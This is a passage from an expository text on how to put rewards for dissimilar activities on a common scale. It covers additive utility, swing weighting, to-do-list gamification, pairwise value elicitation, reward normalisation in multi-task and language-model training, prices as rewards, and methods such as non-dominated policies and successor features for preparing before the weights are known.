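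### How sensible rewards fail together

Dividing each score by its maximum gives 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. This removes the obvious mistake, but it assumes that a perfect day of letters matters as much as a perfect day of research, which nobody has said. The manager, the mechanic and the scientist each compared results within one activity, but a common scale also requires comparing different activities with each other.

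Goals measured in common units can still be counted twice. In an example from *Optimal to-do list gamification* (Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder, 2021), a student gives 1000 points to a course on the mathematics of machine learning, 500 to a seminar and 5000 to a master's degree in machine learning. The course and the seminar may well count towards the degree. If the student had that in mind when she chose 5000, the value of passing the course is counted twice, once as a goal and once as a step towards the degree. She could avoid this by asking what the course would be worth to her if it led to nothing else. Regan and Boutilier suggest asking people to compare whole policies, which separates long-term value from reward, but they note that such comparisons are mentally demanding.

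A fixed reward can also become wrong as circumstances change. Suppose a day of answering letters is worth 0.6 when a week's post has piled up and 0.3 the day after, while a repair is always worth 0.5. An agent with a fixed reward of 0.6 for letters never repairs anything. To alternate sensibly, it needs a reward that depends on the backlog, so the state must include the backlog.

Finally, activities affect each other's worth. Mending a generator and connecting a building to the mains may each be worth 0.5, but doing both is worth little more than doing one. By contrast, writing a computer program makes its manual worth more, because the manual is useless alone. No list of separate rewards can represent either case.

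### The additive form and what it requires

The simplest way to combine scores is a weighted sum. If an outcome has attributes x₁ to xₙ, its utility is

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = λ₁u₁(x₁) + … + λₙuₙ(xₙ),

where each uᵢ scores one attribute from 0 to 1 and the weights λᵢ add up to 1. Boutilier, in *CSC 2534 Lecture Slides*, illustrates this with a car. Its colour has a weight of 0.2, its number of doors 0.3 and its power 0.5. A red two-door car with 280 horsepower scores 1.0, 1.0 and 0.7 on the three attributes, so its utility is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.85.

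The additive form is valid only if the person is indifferent between any two gambles that give each attribute's outcomes the same probabilities, however those outcomes are combined. For example, one coin flip could decide whether the repair and the project both succeed or both fail, and another could decide which one of them succeeds. Each job has a 50% chance of success in both gambles, so a user with additive utility is indifferent between them. A user who will lose her contract unless something succeeds prefers the second, and no choice of weights can represent that preference.

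The additive form greatly reduces how many numbers have to be set. Ten activities with four possible results each have over a million combinations, but scoring the activities separately takes only 40 scores and ten weights. The prenatal model of Chajewska and colleagues is a compromise. Scoring every combination of its five attributes would take 108 numbers, and scoring each attribute separately would take 13. The model uses 27 because it lets some attributes interact in small groups and adds up the groups' scores.

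This compromise is a generalised additive model. Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, finds that an interviewer can learn most of such a model by asking about a few attributes at a time. The interviewer must also ask some questions about complete outcomes, because only those put the scores of different groups of attributes on the same scale. Boutilier says earlier work on choosing questions by regret ignored this.

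In *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2011) apply the additive form to agents that act over many steps. They develop rules for choosing questions about the parts of the reward, and exact and approximate algorithms for finding a robust policy while those parts are only partly known. They tested these on a computer system that manages its own resources and on technology that assists people. The additive form shortens the list of rewards, and the rules for choosing questions make it unnecessary to ask about many of those that remain. But if the attributes interact, the agent will form a precise estimate of the wrong function, as the programs that assumed linear rewards did in Mindermann and colleagues' tests.

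### Swing weighting

Decision analysts often obtain the weights by swing weighting. The user first imagines the worst possible week, in which the letters go unanswered, the machine stays broken and the research question stays open. She then picks the one she would most like to change from its worst result to its best. Suppose she picks the research question, and the interviewer gives that change 100 points. She then rates repairing the machine at 60 and answering the letters at 40. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for the research, 0.3 for the machine and 0.2 for the letters.

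| Activity | Expert's score as a share of the maximum | Swing weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Repair | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Research | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The agent now puts research first and letters last, the reverse of what the raw numbers implied.

A weight describes a particular change, so it depends on how far apart the worst and best results are. If the most the agent could achieve this week were half as valuable as a full answer to the research question, that change should get 50 points instead of 100, and its weight would fall to 1/3. Someone asked only how important research is will probably give the same answer in both cases. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in 1993 that people adjust their weights too little when the range changes.

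She can check the weights against her choices. If they are right, she should be as happy to have only the research question solved as to have both the machine mended and the letters answered, since 60 + 40 = 100. If she finds that absurd, at least one of the weights is wrong. The check also exposes any interaction between the machine and the letters, which the sum leaves out.

Health economists have tried a similarly direct approach. *A New Valuation Method*, from OHE, a British health economics institute, describes interviews in which people say how much each dimension of health matters to them, how much each level of it matters, and how the dimensions interact. Their answers produce a complete utility function for each person, whereas the usual methods, such as the standard gamble and the time trade-off, collect judgements of a sample of health states and infer the values of the rest. But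 the students Lichtenstein and Slovic studied gave prices that contradicted their own choices, so stated weights may not predict what the same person would choose.

### Trade-offs that nobody chose

Designers who write weights directly into a reward function also set exchange rates between activities, often without calculating them. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) examines reward functions from published research on self-driving cars. One of its checks compares the reward for progress with the penalty for a crash.

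Suppose a car receives a reward of 1 for each metre driven and −1,000 for each collision. Standing still earns 0, and so does driving with one collision per kilometre, so any policy that crashes even slightly less often than that scores better than staying parked. Knox and colleagues found that, under reward functions in the literature, a car could crash far more often than their estimate for drunk teenage drivers and still score better than a parked one. The researchers who wrote those functions presumably didn't think such driving was acceptable. They had chosen a collision penalty that looked large beside the other numbers in the function.

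The check needs no special training, so it is useful for the assistant too. If a day of research earns 0.45 and a day of answering letters earns 0.16, the assistant can ask a user whether she would really leave almost three days of letters unanswered for one day of research. She may find this much easier to judge than the two numbers.

### Points for a to-do list

A long to-do list can contain very dissimilar activities. Stojcheski and colleagues, at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, built software that turns such a list into points. The user enters a value and a deadline for each goal and a time estimate for each task. The software assumes that tasks take 1.39 times as long as the user expects, because people usually underestimate how long their work takes.

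It treats the list as a semi-Markov decision process, an MDP whose actions can take different lengths of time. Each hour of work carries a penalty. Finishing a goal earns its value multiplied by 1/(1 + β), where β increases with how far she runs past the deadlines. If each hour of delay adds 0.1 to β, a goal finished ten hours late is worth half its original value.

Under these rewards, all the work comes before any of the benefit. Someone who looks only at the next reward will therefore procrastinate, and Stojcheski and colleagues assume that people tend to behave this way. Their remedy is reward shaping, which adds an incentive to each step without changing which plan is best. In its standard form, with an action that takes one time step, the shaped reward is

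r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V is the long-term value under the best policy, s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it.

In the earlier example of fetching a tool, finishing the job earns 1 and γ is 0.9, so V is 0.9 without the tool and 1 with it. Fetching the tool gets 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. Finishing the job then gets 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Putting the tool back gets 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. The best action always gets zero and every mistake gets less, so even an agent that never looks ahead will choose correctly. The agent can no longer profit by fetching the tool over and over, because each round trip loses points.

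Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward r preserves the best policy for any function Φ of the state, even a poor estimate of V. The intermediate terms cancel, so every plan's total changes by the same amount. Designers can use this theorem to reward progress safely, but not to decide what the goals are worth, because those values are already in r.

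A list of zeros and negative numbers would motivate few people. Stojcheski and colleagues therefore multiply the incentives by 1.1 and add the same constant to every task, so that the points on the list add up to the total value of the goals. The constant doesn't affect the order of the tasks, but it could affect the choice between working and stopping unless stopping gets the same constant.

On the student's first day, the software gives 686 points to solving exercises for the mathematics course, 684 to writing them up, 683 to reading a paper for the seminar and 619 to reading the examination rules for her degree. The degree has by far the highest value, 5000, yet its task gets the fewest points, probably partly because the degree takes much longer. By her estimates, the course is worth about 14 points an hour, the seminar 12 and the degree 10. The software checks that the values and the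 values per hour lie within set ranges, and asks the user to change any that don't. This may catch a typing error, but it can't show whether 5000 is the right value for a degree.

### Why idling beat a goal worth 5000

The first version assumed that the user could finish everything on time. *Optimal To-Do List Gamification for Long Term Planning* (Consul, Stojcheski and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption and adds several layers of sub-goals, some of which the user can mark as essential. The user can also give a task its own value, separate from the goal it serves. The paper's case study has three goals.

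| Goal | Value | Estimated time | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1000 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 500 | 23 | 50 |
| C | 5000 | 505 | 50 |

A simulated user always does the task with the most points. She completes goal A, then goal B. The software then recommends that she stop, because idling has 10.11 points and the best remaining task, C11, has 7.0, even though C11 belongs to the goal worth 5000.

The 5000 points depend on finishing every essential task, and in goal C every task is essential. The work would take about 505 units of time, or about 700 with the allowance for overruns, but the deadline is at 50. Suppose each unit of delay adds 0.1 to β and each unit of work subtracts 0.2 points. Finishing about 650 units late would reduce the value from 5000 to about 75, and the work would subtract about 140. The resulting points reflect what the user can still gain by working, which may be very different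 from the value she entered.

A task's points also change as she works, even if her values don't. Task A23 starts at 323 points and rises to 940 once the other half of goal A is complete. A user who read the points as the task's worth would conclude that its worth had nearly tripled.

The advice to avoid the bulk of goal C is robust. Its four longest-term tasks, which belong to the sub-goal that cannot be finished in time, each have about −400 points, so idling beats them at any value above that. The comparison with C11 is much more delicate. C11 takes one unit of time, and the user gave it a value of 5 in itself. In the model, idling earns a reward R at every step for ever, or R/(1 − γ) in total. Doing C11 first delays all of this by one step, which loses exactly R. Apart from overruns, she should therefore do C11 before she stops if

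5 − (cost of one unit of effort) > R.

So the decision depends on R, the value of leisure. Stojcheski and colleagues say they chose it arbitrarily as a small positive constant, and they leave measuring how much people value leisure compared with their goals to later work. If idling had been worth less than 7.0 points, the same rule would have recommended that the user work on C11. If it had been worth more than 526, the rule would have recommended stopping with one task of goal B unfinished. Nothing she entered determines which recommendation is right. The model also makes idling permanent, so it cannot represent a temporary break, such as an afternoon off.

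Without a value for leisure, the software would still need some other rule for when to stop, and a rule such as "continue while anything has positive points" gives leisure a value of zero. For the assistant, the equivalent of leisure is leaving a day free or saving electricity, and a designer can easily forget to specify its value.

Consul and colleagues tested their method on 28 cases they wrote to cover different situations. In every case, the simulated user did as well with the approximate points as with exactly computed ones. The method could handle nine goals with 576 tasks in total. These tests show that the software finds a good plan for the values it receives. They didn't involve people, so they can't show whether users enter values they would stand by or whether the points make anyone more productive. Both papers also leave tasks that serve several goals to future work, so the student's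 degree and her course remain separate items.

### Relative values for research

Someone who sets the reward for a degree at 5000 could as easily have chosen 4000, with little basis for either number. An alternative is to ask how many times more valuable one item is than another. *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* gives the example of asking specialists how much more valuable Darwin's *The Origin of Species* is than a book on intelligent design. The answers are ratios, and assigning a value to any one item places the others on the same scale.

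The answers will rarely agree exactly. Someone might say that study A is worth 10 times as much as B, that B is worth 10 times as much as C, and that A is worth only 20 times as much as C. One standard solution is to take logarithms, which turn ratios into differences, and find the values that fit all the answers with the smallest total squared error. In this example, A comes out about 5.8 times as valuable as B, B about 5.8 times as valuable as C, and A about 34 times as valuable as C. The method produces a scale however badly the answers conflict, so anyone using it should also report how much they conflict.

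Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, asked six researchers from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, to put 15 very different research documents on one scale by comparing them. Each spent one to two hours on the task. Their results varied greatly, with one researcher's values spanning about five orders of magnitude and another's almost thirteen. The same researcher also gave different answers when similar comparisons were presented in a different form. Sempere suggests that people in the movement may have rather undeveloped views about what different projects are worth.

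*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) describes a later experiment on real funding decisions. Six researchers, including Ozzie Gooen, who had also taken part in the first experiment, valued nine grants made by a large charitable funder. The grants ranged from about $100,000 to over $1 million and paid for very different things, including fellowships, machine-learning security and a seminar series on policy. The researchers estimated in hindsight how much difference each grant had made, giving ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answer.

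Each person first estimated the value of the grants in two ways. One was a series of pairwise comparisons. In the other, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, and then compared the reference grants with a year of work by a well-known researcher. In many cases, one person's two 90% ranges for the same grant did not overlap. This is a more serious failure than disagreement between people, because both ranges came from the same person with the same information. It suggests that 90% confidence was far too high, or that the person had no settled view and each method produced a different one.

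The researchers then saw their own results, made a best guess, discussed the grants for an hour and divided roughly 100 points among them. For a grant for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI, the widest final range ran from 0.1 to 1000 and the narrowest from 48 to 90, while another ran from below zero to 54. Sempere notes that all six ranges overlap, and calls the agreement after discussion a weak sign of accuracy. The overlap is weak evidence because the widest range overlaps with almost anything, and the range that starts at 48 overlaps with the one that ends at 54 by only six points. The researchers may also have moved towards each other under social pressure. Sempere proposes having a separate group make its own estimates, which would help show whether the agreement came from social pressure or shared knowledge.

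Negative values were also a problem, because some researchers thought certain grants might have done harm, and it makes no sense to say that a useful grant is "so many times more valuable" than a harmful one. Sempere had combined estimates with a geometric mean, which uses logarithms and fails when some values are negative. Dividing 100 points among the grants was easier for some participants and allows negative numbers. But the points are shares of this particular set, so adding a tenth grant would change them all.

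The main alternative is to estimate each item directly in a unit that matters, such as the reduction in the risk of a global catastrophe. For the Oxford grant, Sempere multiplies a 12% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that this happens in Britain, a 90% chance that DeepMind does it, and a 5-point increase, from 50% to 55%, in the chance that it goes well. He reports 0.081%, but 0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05 is 0.162%, so he seems to have multiplied by the initial 50% as well. When he replaced the numbers with ranges, the answer rose to 0.52%.

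These figures inspire little confidence, but the slip supports Sempere's argument that the direct method lets others inspect and challenge each step. Nobody can find a similar slip in the judgement that one grant is worth 3.3 times as much as another, because it shows no steps. Sempere recommends explicit models for important decisions and relative estimates for quick ones. Relative estimates may also remain valid when the unit changes, an advantage he credits to Gooen. If people come to think that the future is twice as large as they had supposed, all the absolute values may double while the ratios stay the same, provided the change affects every item alike.

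Even the quick method would take a designer a fair amount of time. The whole exercise took 20 to 40 hours, or roughly 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. The participants also judged projects whose results they could already look up. An agent choosing its next project has to make the estimate beforehand, which is harder.

### Exchange rates inside a training program

Developers who train one agent on many tasks need a common scale for a different reason. If one game gives rewards in single points and another in thousands, the second causes much larger changes to the agent's neural network and can outweigh what the agent learns from the first.

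*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that learnt 49 Atari games with the same settings. Its developers clipped the rewards, counting every gain as 1 and every loss as −1. In Ms. Pac-Man, a dot is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but after clipping both count as 1. Clipping the assistant's rewards would likewise make answering one letter count as much as completing the research.

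Adaptive normalisation keeps more of the information about the relative sizes of rewards. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) introduced Pop-Art, a method that tracks the average and spread of the returns a program is trying to predict and rescales them as they change. With each rescaling, it also adjusts the last layer of the network so that the rescaling itself doesn't alter the predictions. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues later used Pop-Art to train a single agent on 57 Atari games. The method gives each game a similar influence on training, whatever its points are worth, while still counting a ghost for more than a dot within a game.

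Rescaling each game's rewards to the same spread is reasonable when somebody else decides which game the agent plays, because the scale affects only how much the agent learns from each. But it can distort the choices of an assistant that picks its own activities. Suppose a day's letters are always worth between 0.19 and 0.21, while a day on the new project may be worth 0.2 or 0.9. If the designer rescales both to the same spread and the assistant chooses by the rescaled rewards, a slightly better batch of letters can count for as much as the success of the project.

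Developers of language models meet the same problem when they train on mathematics, programming and conversation together. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), produces several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a developer multiplies all programming rewards by 10 to make programming count for more, the division cancels the change. How much each task counts then depends on other things, such as its share of the prompts.

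The division also changes the weight of individual prompts. If one of eight answers is right, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the division triples the signal, but if four are right, it is 0.5 and the signal only doubles. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a bias towards very easy or very hard prompts and proposes leaving out the division. Without it, however, a task with rewards from 0 to 100 will again outweigh one with rewards from 0 to 1.

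When an answer receives several rewards, it also matters whether they are normalised before or after they are added. Suppose a program scores two answers 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for format, and the worse answer fails both tests. The totals are 2 and 0 if the better answer passes both tests, and 1 and 0 if it passes only one. Normalising these totals gives the better answer 1 and the worse one −1 in both cases. *GDPO* (2026) instead normalises each reward separately before adding them, so that passing both tests counts for more than passing one. The developer still has to choose the weights for correctness and format.

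Another possibility is to compare how strongly each task changes the model. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) found that some tasks produce much larger updates than others without leading to larger improvements. Correcting this could make training more efficient, but it would not show whether an improvement in mathematics is worth more than the same improvement in conversation, because the size of an update measures its effect on the network and not its benefit to anyone.

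### Prices as rewards

Money already puts work as varied as writing letters, making repairs and doing research on one scale, and two benchmarks for language models use it. *SWE-Lancer* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 1,400 freelance software jobs for which clients had paid a total of $1 million, from $50 for fixing a small fault to $32,000 for building a feature. A model's score is the amount it would have earned. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. It estimates each task's value in dollars by multiplying the hours a professional needs by a typical hourly wage, but its main measure, how often experts prefer a model's work to a professional's, gives every task equal weight.

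A freelance payment sets a lower limit on what the client thought the job was worth, since the client may have been willing to pay far more. Hours multiplied by wages instead measure what the work costs to produce. On that measure, a report that takes two days is worth twice as much as one that takes a day, even if nobody reads it.

The main advantage of prices over the other methods in this section is that people actually paid them. A developer who uses a freelance price doesn't have to ask anyone to imagine a swing or divide 100 points. But a price also depends on how many people can do the job and how much money the buyer has, so repairs at a hospital that can't pay may be worth more than a feature for a rich company. Prices also leave out harm to third parties and work that nobody sells. And a price for one job may not hold for a thousand, because of the same problem of diminishing returns.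 If an agent floods the market with reports, the next report is worth less.

Wages are least useful for valuing the new project, because a researcher earns the same daily wage whether the day's work turns out to be worth 0.2 or 0.9. If a repairer earns $300 a day and a researcher $400, an agent that maximises the value of its labour will always do research, however likely it thinks the project is to succeed.

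### Values without an exchange rate

All these methods assume that a suitable rate exists, even if it is hard to find. In *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) argue instead that moral systems and human values each matter in their own right, with no precise rate of conversion between them.

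Philosophers have an argument for this view that doesn't depend on anyone being confused. Joseph Raz discussed a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. She may judge that neither career is better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law better. Yet she may judge that neither is better even with the raise, so they were not equal. A single utility number for each career can't represent these judgments, because if the numbers differ, one career is better, and if they are equal, the raise must make law better. Her preferences violate completeness, the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

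The usual reply is that she has to choose anyway, and so does the agent. The agent's choices imply an exchange rate even if nobody names one. Suppose a repair produces 5 units of reliability and the project produces 3 units of knowledge. If the agent chooses the repair over the project, it acts as if a unit of knowledge were worth at most 5/3 units of reliability. If it chooses the project the next day in the same circumstances, it acts as if a unit of knowledge were worth at least 5/3.

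Smith and colleagues want an agent to avoid very bad results on any objective, so they transform each score before adding them up. In one version, a positive score x becomes ln(x + 1), and a negative score becomes 1 − exp(−x). Each additional unit of gain then counts for less, and each additional unit of loss counts for more. In a test where an agent had to deliver bottles that broke when it dropped them, this version learnt faster than an earlier method that used thresholds.

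Suppose a plan scores 5 on one objective and −2 on another. Its plain total is 3, but its transformed total is 1.79 − 6.39 = −4.60, so the agent would choose to do nothing, which scores 0. If the second objective were measured in units ten times as large, its score would be −0.2 and the transformed total would be 1.57, so the agent would carry out the plan. The formula has a scaling factor for each objective to deal with this, but Smith and colleagues left all of them at 1. For small changes around zero, this trades the objectives one for one. Diminishing returns and caution about losses are good reasons to use a curved function, but the designer still has to set the rate at which one objective trades against another.

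Still, choosing an option doesn't necessarily show that it was better. The designer can allow for this by specifying a range of rates instead of one. Suppose a unit of knowledge is worth between 1 and 3 units of reliability. The project, which produces 3 units of knowledge, is then worth between 3 and 9, and the repair is worth 5, so neither is better at every rate. Raising the repair's worth to 6 doesn't change this, just as the raise didn't settle the choice of career. But a smaller project that produced 1 unit of knowledge would be worth at most 3, so the agent could reject it in favor of the repair without knowing the exact rate.

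An agent that accepts any exchange it doesn't consider worse can end up with something worse than it started with. For example, it might swap the improved repair for the project, and then the project for the ordinary repair. It can avoid this by remembering what it has given up and refusing any option that is worse than that at every rate in the range. When the range doesn't settle a choice, the designer still has to provide a rule, such as asking the user or keeping to the present activity. Asking is better when the user could narrow the range by thinking about it. If she has thought about it and still finds neither option better, asking again will only press her for a number she doesn't have.

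## Preparing for goals before their values are known

A user may know that she cares about both repairs and research results before she can say how many repairs one result is worth. An agent can work out how much of each its policies would produce, then apply her exchange rate once she has chosen it.

Suppose the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of repairs and the number of results. A policy's value is then

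V = w₁F₁ + … + wₙFₙ,

where each w is a weight and each F is the expected discounted total of one feature under that policy. The totals depend on the policy and the environment, but not on the weights. For example, an agent might have three plans for a week. Leave discounting aside, and let a repair be worth 1 and a result w.

| Plan | Repairs | Results | Value if w = 1 | Value if w = 1.5 | Value if w = 2 |
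|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Laboratory | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Mixed | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4 |

The workshop plan is best when w is below 1.5, and the laboratory plan is best when w is above 1.5. The mixed plan is never best, so the agent can discard it now and later needs to find out only whether w is more than 1.5. A coin flip between the workshop and laboratory plans beats the mixed plan on both counts, averaging 3.5 repairs and 1 result, although neither plan does so alone.

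### Finding every policy that could be best

In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) call a policy non-dominated if it is optimal for at least one reward function in the feasible set. An agent that has a list of all these policies and their feature totals can find the best one for any feasible reward by multiplying each policy's totals by the reward weights and comparing the results. The list also makes minimax regret faster to calculate, because the imaginary adversary's rival policy is always on it.

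The πWitness algorithm starts a list with the best policy for an arbitrary feasible reward. It takes each policy on the list, changes the action in one state, and looks for a feasible reward under which the changed policy beats every policy on the list. If it finds one, it computes the best policy for that reward and adds it to the list. The list is complete when no such reward exists for any one-state change to any policy on it. This works because, if a policy is not optimal for a given reward, changing its action in a single state can always improve it.

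The length of the list depends mainly on how many separate numbers define the reward. Regan and Boutilier tested random MDPs with 64 states:

| Numbers defining the reward | Average number of non-dominated policies | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

Adding states mattered much less. When the reward depended on only two attributes, the average number of policies rose from about 3 with 4 states to 11 with 64 states.

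A partial list of policies may be enough. If w is at most 2, an agent that knows only the workshop plan loses at most 1 compared with the best of the three. In general, if the best listed policy is never more than ε worse than the best policy overall, a minimax-regret calculation using the list gives a policy whose largest regret is within 2ε of the minimum. In MDPs with 256 states, the relative error in minimax regret was below 2% with 500 policies. Finding them took under two hours on average, but each later calculation took less than 0.4 seconds, fast enough to repeat after every answer from a user.

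Oh and Kim find the same policies by dividing the feasible rewards into regions, each with its own best policy. Their algorithm works out the boundaries of one region, crosses each boundary and computes the best policy on the other side. In the example, it would start with the workshop plan and find the laboratory plan by crossing w = 1.5. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of policies, whereas πWitness has to compare each candidate with an ever longer list. But with 5 actions and 64 states there can be up to 5⁶⁴ policies, more than 10⁴⁴, so no algorithm can guarantee a complete list in reasonable time. An approximate version, tested on MDPs of this size with about 10,700 non-dominated policies on average, reduced the error in minimax regret below 1% in 33 seconds. πWitness did not reach that level in 20 minutes, but it did reach an error below 5% with about a tenth as many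 policies, because it gives priority to the most useful ones.

Neither method shows how much an unfinished list might be missing. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, solve this by checking the corners of the regions, where the loss from a missing policy is always greatest. Suppose the agent has overlooked a balanced plan with 4 repairs and 1 result. At w = 1.5, where the workshop and laboratory plans tie at 5, the balanced plan is worth 5.5. The agent adds it and checks the new crossing points, w = 1 and w = 2. If the agent stops at any stage, it can lose no more than the largest gap it found at that stage. Each answer from the user may also shorten the list. If she says that a result is worth at least 2, the agent can drop the workshop plan and use the time saved to look for policies that suit high values of w.

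### One list for many users

The list does not depend on anyone's preferences, so several users can share it. In *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions*, Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy compute an approximate list once and then ask each user to compare pairs of feature totals. The researchers choose each pair to most nearly halve the set of weights still possible.

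In MDPs with 128 states and three features, their program needed 16 questions per user, compared with 42 for the interactive value iteration described earlier, with about the same error. But preparing the list took 52 minutes and each user's search took nearly 4 more, while the older method took 7 seconds per user. Even with 50 users, the total was about four hours, compared with six minutes for the older method. As with the decision trees discussed earlier, planning first saves the user's time but uses more computing time. The results with four features were also discouraging, since the program found fewer policies than with three and its error more than tripled.

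### Coverage sets for several objectives

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning give an agent a separate reward for each objective and let the user decide the trade-off. Many look for a convex coverage set, which is a set of policies that includes an optimal one for every choice of weights. The workshop and laboratory plans in the original example form such a set. The agent later needs only the weights to choose an optimal policy from the set, as long as value is a weighted sum of the rewards.

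Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) report in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* that the number of policies in such a set often grows exponentially with the number of features. If each new feature doubled the set, 20 features would require about a million policies. A common way to save computation is to train a single neural network that takes the weights as input, but it may perform badly for some weights. Another is to keep a small ensemble of policies. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) found that a single policy trained on a weighted sum covered the possible trade-offs poorly, and an ensemble of a few basis policies covered them much better.

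A convex coverage set can also leave out the policy a user needs if her utility is not a weighted sum. Suppose each of the three original plans delivers exactly the totals in the table, and she needs at least 3 repairs and half a result. If she needs these as an average over many weeks, the agent can alternate between the workshop and the laboratory. But if she needs them in one particular week, the agent has already discarded the mixed plan, which is the only one that meets both requirements.

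Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, argue that one problem can involve several such timescales at once. In their example, three workers share three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. Leaving aside random variation, the most dangerous task gives the most skilled worker a dose of 17.5 a day and the others 28 and 56. Harm rises steeply around 25 in a day and around 400 in a month. If only daily harm mattered, the most skilled worker should always do the task, but over 30 days she would receive a dose of 525. Sharing the task with a colleague lowers her monthly dose but exposes the colleague to more than 25 in a day. Mertens and colleagues say that existing methods handle one timescale at a time, and that nobody has yet optimised for all of them together.

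### Successor features

An agent can also combine policies it has already learnt into a better one. For each policy, it learns the successor features of every state and action, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature if it takes that action and then follows the policy. Multiplying these totals by a new task's weights and adding the results gives the action's long-term value under that policy, without further learning. In generalised policy improvement, the agent calculates each action's value under every policy and takes the action with the highest value under any of them.

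Suppose the laboratory is open on a random half of days. One stored policy repairs something every day, and the other goes to the laboratory every day, even when it is closed. If a day in the open laboratory produces one result, worth 1.5, the repair policy averages 1 a day and the laboratory policy averages 0.75. An agent that combines them goes to the laboratory when it is open and does repairs otherwise, averaging 1.25 a day.

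Barreto and colleagues proved in 2017 that, if the successor features are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state. It may still fall short of the optimum, by at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φ × distance + ε),

where φ is the greatest length of the feature vector, the distance is between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has an optimal policy, and ε is the largest error in the estimated values. With γ = 0.9, φ = 1, a distance of 0.1 and no errors, the loss is at most 2. If the features are non-negative and the weights add up to 1, no policy can be worth more than 10, so this is a useful limit. At a distance of 0.5, the limit is 10 and guarantees nothing.

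Each added feature takes little extra computation, since it means learning only one more total for each stored policy. But guaranteeing an optimal result for all weights may require a full convex coverage set. Alegre and colleagues reduce the number of stored policies with a meta-policy that can apply different weights in different states. They prove that their method finds a collection of policies that is no larger than the convex coverage set and still gives an optimal policy for any weighted sum of the features. In a mining simulation with three features, two or three policies were nearly enough. In a task where a robot arm moves a block, the method's lead over an earlier one grew as the number of features rose from two to eight.

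The meta-policy can also solve some tasks that no weighted sum describes, such as collecting every item of one kind before touching the other. But the method still has to train the meta-policy on enough weights to cover the whole set, so some of the growth in computation remains. Alegre and colleagues expect this training to be easier because the meta-policy can often keep the same weights for many steps, and they report computing times similar to or shorter than those of rival methods.

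All this assumes that the features capture what the user will care about. Mertens and colleagues note that a designer can represent any reward for being in a state by making each state its own feature. But someone must then supply a weight for every state, and features were meant to avoid the need for such a long list of rewards.

### Exploring before there is any reward

In reward-free exploration, the agent learns how its environment works without receiving any reward, so that it can plan for whatever reward it gets later. In 2020, Chi Jin and colleagues gave a method that guarantees the agent can compute policies within ε of the best for any number of later rewards, without returning to the environment. The amount of exploration needed does not depend on the number of rewards, but it grows roughly with the square of the number of states. When the reward is known from the start, it need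 only grow in proportion to the number of states.

This guarantee applies to environments with a manageable number of states. For larger ones, researchers use neural networks without such a firm guarantee. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) adapts a network that learns policies for many possible rewards at once. Once the reward is known, the program uses it to score a sample of recorded experience, condenses the scores into a short list of numbers, and uses that list to select the policy.

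The original reward-free method did poorly on standard multi-objective tasks, probably because the agent spent much of its time on behaviour that no likely user would want. Chen and colleagues showed the agent the separate objectives during training and used randomly chosen weights to guide its exploration. After 3 million steps, their version was the best or close to the best on simulated robot tasks with up to five objectives. It did almost as well when they trained it on only a few sets of weights. Knowing which objectives a user might care about therefore helps, even before she decides how much each one matters.

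Chen and colleagues also trained a hopping robot on two objectives and then added others, such as jump height, without retraining. This is encouraging for a project whose value depends on something nobody had listed. But someone must still be able to score past experience for the new objective, and that experience must include the relevant situations. They name exploration as the main limitation, especially in complex environments or where rewards are rare.

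### Why a larger menu can be worth more

Preparation is wasted if the agent uses up what a goal requires before anyone knows the goal's value. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), the economist David Kreps studied why someone would keep options open. He considered a person who chooses a menu today and one item from it later.

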